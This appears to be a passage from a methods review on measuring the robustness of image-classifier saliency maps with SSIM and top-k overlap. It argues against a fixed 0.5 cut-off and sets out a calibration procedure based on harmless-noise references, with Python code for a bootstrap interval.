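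In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a smoothing filter inside the network. On 1,000 test images per dataset, adding the filter raised SSIM further than adversarial training alone, most clearly on ImageNette. But they altered the images with Gaussian noise, so the results don't directly measure how similar the maps stay when an adversary targets them. The networks were not very robust to attacks on the prediction. On ImageNette, with pixel changes of at most 1/255, accuracy under attack was 1.6 per cent after ordinary training, 12.2 per cent after adversarial training and 13.5 per cent with the filter.

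The steadier maps were not consistently less faithful. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how quickly performance fell, with a higher score for a faster fall. For plain gradients on ImageNette, the score was 0.13 after both ordinary and adversarial training and 0.19 with the filter. For Integrated Gradients on pictures of clothing, it was 0.32 after ordinary training, 0.31 after adversarial training and 0.28 with the filter.

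Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated plain gradient maps for pictures of clothing and small photographs on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced each map. Such human ratings are rare in this literature.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With smoothing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
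| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants described the ordinary maps as noisy and the adversarially trained ones as sharper but incomplete. Their preference was clear, though even the best maps scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The trust ratings are more troubling than Bhusal and colleagues suggest, because participants put more trust in the less accurate networks. On both datasets, the ordinary network was right about 90 per cent of the time and the other two about 80 per cent. Participants also never saw maps from before and after an alteration side by side, so we cannot infer from their answers what drop in SSIM a person would notice.

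### Is a stable map a faithful one?

In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) report SSIM and top-k overlap side by side, along with faithfulness. They turned the first 50,176 bytes of malicious programs into images in eight ways, such as making each byte a grey pixel or plotting how often each pair of bytes occurs. For each type of image, they trained a MobileNetV2 network to recognise 17 malware families. They then added faint Gaussian noise to 50 images per type, five times each, and compared the Grad-CAM maps.

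Faithfulness was measured as the network's average confidence in the correct family while pixels were revealed on a blank image, most salient first, minus its average confidence while the same pixels were masked in the full image.

| Image type | Faithfulness | SSIM | Overlap of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte pairs, polar | 0.229 | 0.485 | 0.658 |
| Entropy, Hilbert curve | 0.121 | 0.708 | 0.766 |
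| Byte class | 0.118 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Byte pairs, Cartesian | 0.106 | 0.707 | 0.729 |
| Hybrid | 0.095 | 0.838 | 0.832 |
| Spiral | 0.081 | 0.474 | 0.513 |
| Greyscale | 0.056 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Byte class, Hilbert curve | 0.053 | 0.872 | 0.832 |

In Bhavikatti and Stamp's results for eight image types, the rank correlation between stability and faithfulness is about −0.43 when stability is measured by SSIM and −0.24 when it is measured by overlap. With only eight types, correlations of that size often arise by chance. The byte-class images rank third in faithfulness and first in overlap, while the spiral images do poorly on every measure. Bhavikatti and Stamp call the stability ranking nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking and see a fundamental tension between the two, but their results support a weaker claim.

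The noise may also have affected some image types more than others. A change of five brightness levels is small in a greyscale image full of varied bytes, but it could matter more in a plot of byte pairs if most pairs are rare and the plot is mostly dark. Each image type also had its own network, with accuracy ranging from 43 to 69 per cent. Even so, the most faithful maps were among the least stable, so a low score after an alteration does not imply that the original map was a bad explanation.

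SSIM and overlap rank the image types almost identically here, with a correlation of 0.90. The maps are smooth and coarse, with 7 × 7 cells, so the top 20 per cent of pixels covers about ten cells. The sparsified maps of Gong and colleagues show that this agreement does not hold for every kind of map.

### The published scores side by side

The table below gives mean scores comparing maps from before and after an alteration. It includes Kamath and colleagues' average for random pixel changes to show how low top-k overlap can fall without an adversary.

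| Experiment | Alteration | Map and network | SSIM | Top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, atelectasis | Attack flips the prediction, holds the map | Plain gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.77 | – |
| Chest radiographs, atelectasis | Attack moves the map to a target | Plain gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.45 | – |
| Repetto and colleagues, skin lesions | Attack on the top pixels | Plain gradient, ResNet-50 | 0.29 | – |
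| Repetto and colleagues, skin lesions | Attack on the top pixels | Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.53 | – |
| Repetto and colleagues, skin lesions | Lower contrast | Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.95 | – |
| Bhavikatti and Stamp, greyscale | Gaussian noise | Grad-CAM, MobileNetV2 | 0.84 | 0.84 (top 20%) |
| Bhavikatti and Stamp, byte pairs, polar | Gaussian noise | Grad-CAM, MobileNetV2 | 0.49 | 0.66 (top 20%) |
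| Kamath and colleagues, ImageNet | Random change to every pixel | Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | – | 0.26 (top 1,000) |

Most of these rows cannot be compared. For example, the plain gradient scores of 0.45 and 0.29 don't show that the second attack was more damaging, because the attacks had different goals. The first aimed for a particular map, while the second aimed only to move importance away from certain pixels. The networks and images also differ. Repetto and colleagues discard negative attributions, and a different treatment of signs, scaling, value range or window could produce a gap this large even if the attacks were identical.

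The chance level is 0.20 for the two overlap figures from the malware images and 0.02 for the ImageNet figure. Only the malware rows have both SSIM and overlap scores, but those images were altered with noise, so they cannot show how far the two scores diverge under attack. Gong and colleagues measured both under attack but plotted the results as curves.

Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, because the network, images and preparation stay the same. For Grad-CAM++, the score fell from 0.95 under a mild corruption to 0.53 under an attack on the same kind of image. For the chest radiographs, the score was 0.77 when the attacker tried to preserve the map and 0.45 when the attacker replaced it.

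## Setting a threshold and judging "SSIM below 0.5"

The published scores do not form separate clusters for intact and degraded explanations, so anyone reporting that an attack has degraded an explanation must choose a threshold. An SSIM of 0.5 is a tempting choice because it is a round number, about halfway between the scores for identical maps and unrelated noise.

### Cut-offs in the literature

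A short search of the literature turned up no paper that treats an SSIM below 0.5 as proof of a degraded saliency map. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, come closest with this scale of perceived similarity between images:

| SSIM | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | Excellent |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | Good |
| 0.88 to 0.95 | Fair |
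| 0.5 to 0.88 | Poor |
| Below 0.5 | Bad |

They credit the scale to the paper in which Wang and colleagues introduced SSIM. *A Novel Methodology for Mapping Objective Video Quality Metrics* (Moldovan, Ghergulescu and Muntean, 2014) lists the same five bands for video but cites a different paper for them. "Bad" is the label viewers would supposedly give a heavily compressed clip and has nothing to do with heatmaps.

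Even for video, the bands are not very reliable. Moldovan and colleagues note that few researchers have published such translations from scores to ratings. They compared SSIM with viewers' ratings in three collections of compressed clips and found a correlation of 0.90 for the lowest-resolution clips, 0.86 for the next and 0.71 for the high-definition ones. For the high-definition clips that people watched on a tablet, it was only 0.62. They then built their own translation using another quality measure, which fitted the ratings better than SSIM did.

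Their method would work for saliency maps too. Researchers would show people pairs of maps, ask how similar they look, fit a curve to the ratings as a function of SSIM, and find the SSIM at which the average rating drops from one label to the next. The resulting cut-off would at least be based on heatmaps, although two maps can look alike even when only one of them explains the prediction.

Sriram and Conati use a threshold of 0.99, not 0.5, in the weight-randomisation test, where the map ought to change. They count a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings SSIM below 0.99, because they want at least a minimal change. This cut-off is so lenient that a method can pass by accident. For example, they test LIME, whose random perturbations can bring the SSIM between two maps of the same image below 0.99 even when the network is unchanged.

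In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) use the saliency maps of a skin-lesion classifier to separate lesions from the surrounding skin, so they want to know which maps they can rely on. They add faint Gaussian noise to each image three times, compare the resulting Grad-CAM maps with the original map, and flag the image as unstable if the average SSIM is below 0.7. They give no reason for choosing that value.

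The finding that a quarter of the explanations are unstable depends heavily on an unexplained cut-off of 0.7. Across 3,000 images, the median SSIM was 0.766, and 24.8 per cent of the images scored below 0.7. A cut-off of 0.766 would have flagged half the images, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged hardly any, since the lowest score was 0.451.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Attia and Mukherjee choose a threshold in a better way, based on how often an ordinary image should fail. To decide whether a new image resembles the training data, they compute a similarity score for each image in a validation set and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of those scores, so 95 per cent of the validation images pass. On a separate test set of 342 images from the same source, 93.3 per cent passed.

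### The case for a fixed cut-off

A fixed cut-off is simple because it needs no extra maps and readers can apply it to any published score. If everyone used the same one, readers could compare the share of degraded explanations across papers. It also prevents researchers from choosing a cut-off after seeing their results, when they could make the same attack look severe or harmless.

On smooth maps with few empty regions, an SSIM below 0.5 is also a large drop. If Attia and Mukherjee's scores are roughly normally distributed, only about four of their 3,000 images would fall below 0.5 under faint, harmless noise. If an attacked map from that classifier scored 0.45, such noise would almost certainly not explain the change.

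However, an SSIM of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for every kind of map, so the comparison across papers does not work. In Bhavikatti and Stamp's experiments, faint random noise alone brought the average SSIM below 0.5 for two types of malware image, including the one with the most faithful maps. With a cut-off of 0.5, the average explanation would count as degraded for both types, even though there was no adversary.

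### Why 0.5 fails in both directions

A single extreme pixel or new noise over an unchanged signal can lower SSIM to 0.5 while the explanation stays essentially the same. SSIM can also stay well above 0.5 after a large change, as it did for the two sparse maps whose bright blocks don't overlap and for some of the chest radiograph maps that an attacker had replaced.

Careful preparation prevents some of these errors, but noise and sparsity are properties of the maps themselves and vary between attribution methods, networks and datasets. A different fixed threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.7, would have the same problem.

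Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, makes the same point about SSIM between original and attacked images: "a single loss without baseline is meaningless", and the right baseline varies with the dataset and the model. In that work, the attacker encodes an image, alters the code and decodes it again. Encoding and decoding change the image slightly even without an attack, so Zheng measures the SSIM after this harmless round trip, $S_0$, and reports the attack's effect as a relative drop:

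$$\Delta S = \frac{S_0 - S}{S_0}$$

If the round trip alone gives an SSIM of 0.80 and the attack gives 0.76, the attack's score is 5 per cent below the baseline. Without that baseline, a reader might attribute the whole drop from 1 to 0.76 to the attack.

### Two references

Saliency maps need a similar baseline, the harmless-change reference, which is the scores after non-adversarial changes of comparable size. The unrelated-map reference, the scores between maps of different images, marks the other end of the scale. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) applies both ideas to explanations in words. It compares each image's explanation with those of a lightly and a heavily noised copy, and separately compares explanations of different images to check that they vary.

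*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) derives a threshold from harmless noise. It uses cosine similarity to measure how much Gaussian noise changes each layer's Grad-CAM heatmap, and counts a layer as compromised when its heatmap changes by more than the median amount. The median is too strict for judging single images, because half of the harmlessly altered ones would fail. If the threshold were the 5th percentile of SSIM under the same noise, only one in twenty would fail.

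A baseline can also hide how large the change is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) study attacks on classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions, and explain the predictions with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features. Their stability index divides the average change in the SHAP values at each attack strength by the change at the greatest strength, averages these ratios and subtracts the result from 1. If the change grows in proportion to the attack's strength, the index is 0.5 whether the SHAP values shift a little or a lot. They acknowledge that the index describes only the shape of this growth. A baseline measured with harmless noise avoids the problem because it does not depend on how much damage the attack does.

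### A calibration procedure

1. Fix every setting before computing any score on an attacked image: the explained class, the preparation of the maps, the SSIM window and value range, $k$ for peak overlap, the percentile for the cut-off and the number of images.
2. Add random noise of the same size as the attack to each image, compute its map again and score it against the original map. These scores are the harmless-change reference.
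3. Shuffle the original maps, pair each one with the next and score the pairs. These scores are the unrelated-map reference.
4. Check that the two references lie well apart.
5. Set the cut-off at the 5th percentile of the harmless-change reference.
6. Report the share of attacked images below the cut-off, with an interval.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for peak overlap.

The noise in step 2 is easy to make too weak. If an attack may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, it usually changes many pixels by that full amount, so the root mean square of the change is close to $\epsilon$. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a root mean square of only $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,\epsilon$. Using it would make the harmless-change scores too high and the attack look more effective than it is. Reversing the sign of the attacker's alteration at randomly chosen pixels gives a closer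 match, because every pixel still changes by the same amount but the changes are no longer coordinated.

Noise that looks harmless to a person can still change the prediction. Kiourti and colleagues made copies of a single image with uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, and the network misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. If the attack leaves the predicted class unchanged, the reference should include only noisy copies with that same predicted class, and the paper should report the number excluded.

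One noisy copy per image is enough for the reference. Attia and Mukherjee average three, which suits their purpose, but averages vary less than single scores, so a cut-off based on them would be too high for a single attacked map.

Twenty images are too few to estimate a 5th percentile, because the estimate would lie next to the lowest score. With 200 images, about ten scores lie below the cut-off, and the true false-alarm rate is usually between 2 and 8 per cent.

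Step 4 shows whether the score can detect a change. For detectors of AI-generated images, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reordered the pixels of gradient-based maps almost arbitrarily. For maps like these, the harmless-change reference is close to the unrelated-map reference, so a low score after an attack would reveal little. The two references are also close together for very sparse maps, because even unrelated ones have an SSIM close to 1.

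A single cut-off for all images assumes that their maps are about equally noisy. Where they are not, one can build a reference for each image from $m$ noisy copies. If $b$ of the copies score no higher than the attacked image, the probability of so low a score under harmless noise is about

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

If none of 99 copies scores as low as the attacked image, $p$ is 0.01. This requires 99 extra maps per image, so it is most practical for methods that need only one backward pass per map.

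If the adversary alters the model instead of the image, the harmless change should also alter the model. For example, one can continue the original training for as many steps as the adversary used and compare the maps before and after. This shows how much the maps change from additional training alone, without any attempt to mislead.

### The interval

The share of images below the cut-off is an estimate, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. In single runs, Rajhans and Khawarev found more stable explanations for random forest classifiers than for XGBoost classifiers on all four datasets. On one dataset, the margin was 0.055 in the single run but 0.025 ± 0.082 over five random seeds, and they call the ranking on that dataset inconclusive.

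The following function returns the cut-off, the share of attacked images below it and a 95 per cent interval for that share. It resamples images with replacement and recalculates the cut-off each time, so the interval also reflects the uncertainty of the cut-off.

```python
import numpy as np

def share_below_cutoff(harmless, attacked, q=5, draws=10_000, seed=0):
    # one score per image, in the same order in both arrays
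    harmless, attacked = np.asarray(harmless), np.asarray(attacked)
    cutoff = np.percentile(harmless, q)
    rng, n, shares = np.random.default_rng(seed), len(harmless), []
    for _ in range(draws):
        i = rng.integers(n, size=n)
        shares.append((attacked[i] < np.percentile(harmless[i], q)).mean())
    interval = np.percentile(shares, [2.5, 97.5])
    return cutoff, (attacked < cutoff).mean(), interval
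```

The function treats the images as independent, but ten photographs of one lesion provide less evidence than photographs of ten lesions. If several images show the same patient or scene, the function should draw patients or scenes instead of images, as *Explaining AI-Image Detection* does for its own intervals.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher attacks 200 images and compares two attribution methods, a noisy gradient method and Grad-CAM. All the numbers in this table are invented.

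| | Gradient method | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change, median SSIM | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Harmless change, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Unrelated maps, median SSIM | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Attack, median SSIM | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Attacked images below 0.5 | 94% | 8% |
| Attacked images below the method's own cut-off | 7% (4 to 11%) | 82% (76 to 87%) |

Judged against the references, the attack clearly changed the Grad-CAM maps but changed the gradient maps no more than random noise does. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 suggests the opposite. The gradient method's attacked score of 0.40 is in the middle of the range that random noise produces, and about 95 per cent of harmlessly altered images also score below 0.5 with this method. Grad-CAM's attacked score of 0.70 is above the cut-off, but 95 per cent of harmlessly altered images score at least 0.88.

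The gradient method's 7 per cent is not evidence of an effect, because the cut-off alone produces 5 per cent and the interval includes that value. The table's Wilson intervals, a standard choice for percentages, treat the cut-off as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the cut-off would make the gradient method's interval about a third wider.

The table shows only that this attack changed the gradient method's maps no more than noise did. The method is still not robust, because its maps change considerably under any slight alteration. This is a drawback for users even without an attacker.

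The unrelated-map reference helps to judge the size of a change. If $h$ is the median of the harmless-change reference, $u$ the median of the unrelated-map reference and $s$ the attacked score, then

$$r = \frac{s - u}{h - u}$$

is 1 for a typical harmless change and 0 for a typical pair of unrelated maps. It is 1 for the gradient method and $(0.70 - 0.35)/(0.94 - 0.35) \approx 0.59$ for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM maps have clearly changed, but they are still much more like the originals than maps of other images are.

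Counting images below a cut-off can miss a small change that affects all of them. If the attack lowered every Grad-CAM score by 0.02, few additional images would fall below 0.88. The median difference between each image's harmless and attacked scores is also worth reporting because it would show this drop.

### When SSIM and peak overlap disagree

SSIM and peak overlap are on different scales, and the same noise can lower one far more than the other. The two scores disagree only if exactly one is below its own cut-off.

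| SSIM | Peak overlap | Likely reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below cut-off | Above cut-off | The peaks stayed, but the scale, the faint background or the fine texture changed | Raw maxima; SSIM after smoothing |
| Above cut-off | Below cut-off | A small peak moved, or many pixels had values close to the top-$k$ limit | Share of empty windows; distance between the peaks; LENS |
| Below cut-off | Below cut-off | Both the broad pattern and the peaks changed | Faithfulness |
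| Above cut-off | Above cut-off | No more change than under harmless noise | Signs; explained class |

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) gives an example of the second row, although it compares two separately trained networks rather than maps from before and after an attack. Grad-CAM maps had a high SSIM, which the paper attributes to their concentrated, block-like patterns, but only a modest IoU for the top 500 pixels. In a 7 × 7 map enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, 500 pixels are about half a cell, so the IoU depends almost entirely on which cell is brightest. If two neighbouring cells have nearly equal values and swap ranks, the IoU can fall to almost zero while the rest of the map stays the same. Repeating the comparison with a larger $k$ would show whether this has happened.

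Which score matters more depends on how people use the map. Choosing the main score and the other settings in advance prevents a researcher from reporting whichever score supports the preferred conclusion.

Some researchers may want to count an image as changed if either score is below its cut-off. If both cut-offs are at the 5th percentile, up to 10 per cent of harmlessly altered images would count as changed. Setting both at the 2.5th percentile keeps the total at 5 per cent or less.

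### From "changed" to "worse"

A score below the cut-off shows that the map changed more than it would under harmless noise. The new map may still be accurate if the model now relies on different pixels. Checking whether the explanation has become worse requires testing how well the new map marks the pixels that affect the model's output on the attacked image.

In a deletion test, one replaces the pixels of an image step by step, most important first, and records the class score $f$. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the average drop over $L$ steps is

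$$D = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

A faithful map gives a large $D$ because the score falls early. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful map should make the score rise early.

One can judge an attack by running both tests on the attacked image with three rankings: the new map's, the old map's and a random order. If the new map does better than the old one, the model probably now relies on different parts of the image, and the new map reflects that change. If the old map still does better, the attack has made the explanation worse. If neither beats the random order, the tests provide no evidence that either map explains the prediction.

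The random order matters especially for attacked images, because replacing pixels removes part of the adversarial alteration. The score for the attacker's class may therefore fall steeply whichever pixels are replaced first. A steep fall would then show that the attack is fragile rather than that the map is good.

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) shows why similarity cannot replace such a test. For attacked images, it measures both the map's rank correlation with the original map and the relevance of the marked pixels to the class score. The maps from its method, RelEx, were about as similar to the originals as those from other methods, but marked pixels more relevant to the class score.

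### How reliable are deletion tests?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the metrics used to evaluate saliency maps. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. As a control, they included an edge detector, which highlights outlines in the image without using the network. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

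Gradient-times-input had the largest drop in score when the replacement pixels were the average colour, and SHAP had the largest when they were random colours. The order of deletion mattered even more. When the researchers removed the least important pixels first, which should leave the score high if the map is good, gradient-times-input came last and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector ranks large areas of uniform colour as unimportant, and replacing those with an average colour removes little that the network uses.

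The results for individual images were even less consistent. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, to measure how consistently the methods were ranked from image to image. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Even with the same deletion order, the scores for the two replacement colours correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

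Their results also suggest a partial remedy. For each method, images with a large drop when the most important pixels were removed first also tended to have a large drop when the least important were removed first, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.77. If both drops mainly reflected the quality of the map, we would expect negative correlations. A likely reason is that the network's prediction is more easily disrupted on some images than on others, whichever pixels are removed. Comparing the old and new maps on the same attacked image, and subtracting the drop for a random removal order, removes much of this variation.

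Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and stress that the problems they found can occur but don't always. They advise against relying on one measure. Testing a claim that an attack has made explanations worse therefore means using both deletion and insertion, with at least two kinds of replacement, and averaging over many images. If the results conflict, the evidence supports saying that the explanations changed, but not that they got worse.

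The original map is also worth comparing with a constant map, which gives every pixel the same value. If the original is no better, an attack has little explanation to degrade. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* made this comparison for gradient-based maps on 184 images. It measured infidelity, the gap between the effect that a map predicts for a change to the image and the actual effect. Integrated Gradients scored 3.31 and two versions of Grad-CAM scored 2.14 and 1.22, while the constant maps scored about 1.1 to 1.2. Lower is better, so no gradient-based method beat the constant maps. The constant maps were also perfectly stable under noise, since they never change.

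### A proposal to redefine robustness

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues proposed to change which images the comparison uses. Most studies call two images similar if their pixels are nearly the same. A network can respond very differently to two such images, and the maps should then differ as well. Kiourti and colleagues therefore also require similar outputs. If $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class $y$, an image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

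$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

They define robustness as the average distance $\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2$ between the maps $g$ of such images, where a smaller distance is better. They generate the images by training a separate generative network for each original, which takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

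They tested eight attribution methods, each on a well-trained and a badly trained network. An older measure, which compares maps of neighbouring images in the dataset, ranked the methods differently for the two networks. The new measure gave the same ranking for both. They take this as evidence that the new measure measures the method rather than the network.

The ranking may also be stable because the distance uses the maps' raw values. A method that produces small values gets a small distance even if its pattern changes completely, and the differences in scale between methods may be similar in both networks.

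Their standard of similar output is also loose. In their examples, $\delta$ is 5. If the other raw scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's raw score divides its odds by about 148, which takes a probability of 99.9 per cent down to 87 per cent. Anyone reusing the method should also check the training formula. As printed, it penalises a generated image only while its class score is less than $\delta$ below the original's, so it pushes the scores apart instead of limiting the difference.

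Requiring similar outputs is useful even without the generative network. Researchers studying attacks that keep the prediction can record how much each image's raw class score changed and report separately on the images where it barely changed. A large change in the saliency map is more suspicious for those images, although the model can still produce the same score from different pixels.

Kiourti and colleagues also compared robustness with faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they removed random sets of pixels and correlated each set's importance in the map with the resulting change in the class score. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input were less robust and more faithful. They asked whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. If there is, choosing an attribution method for its high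 SSIM under attack could mean choosing a less faithful one.
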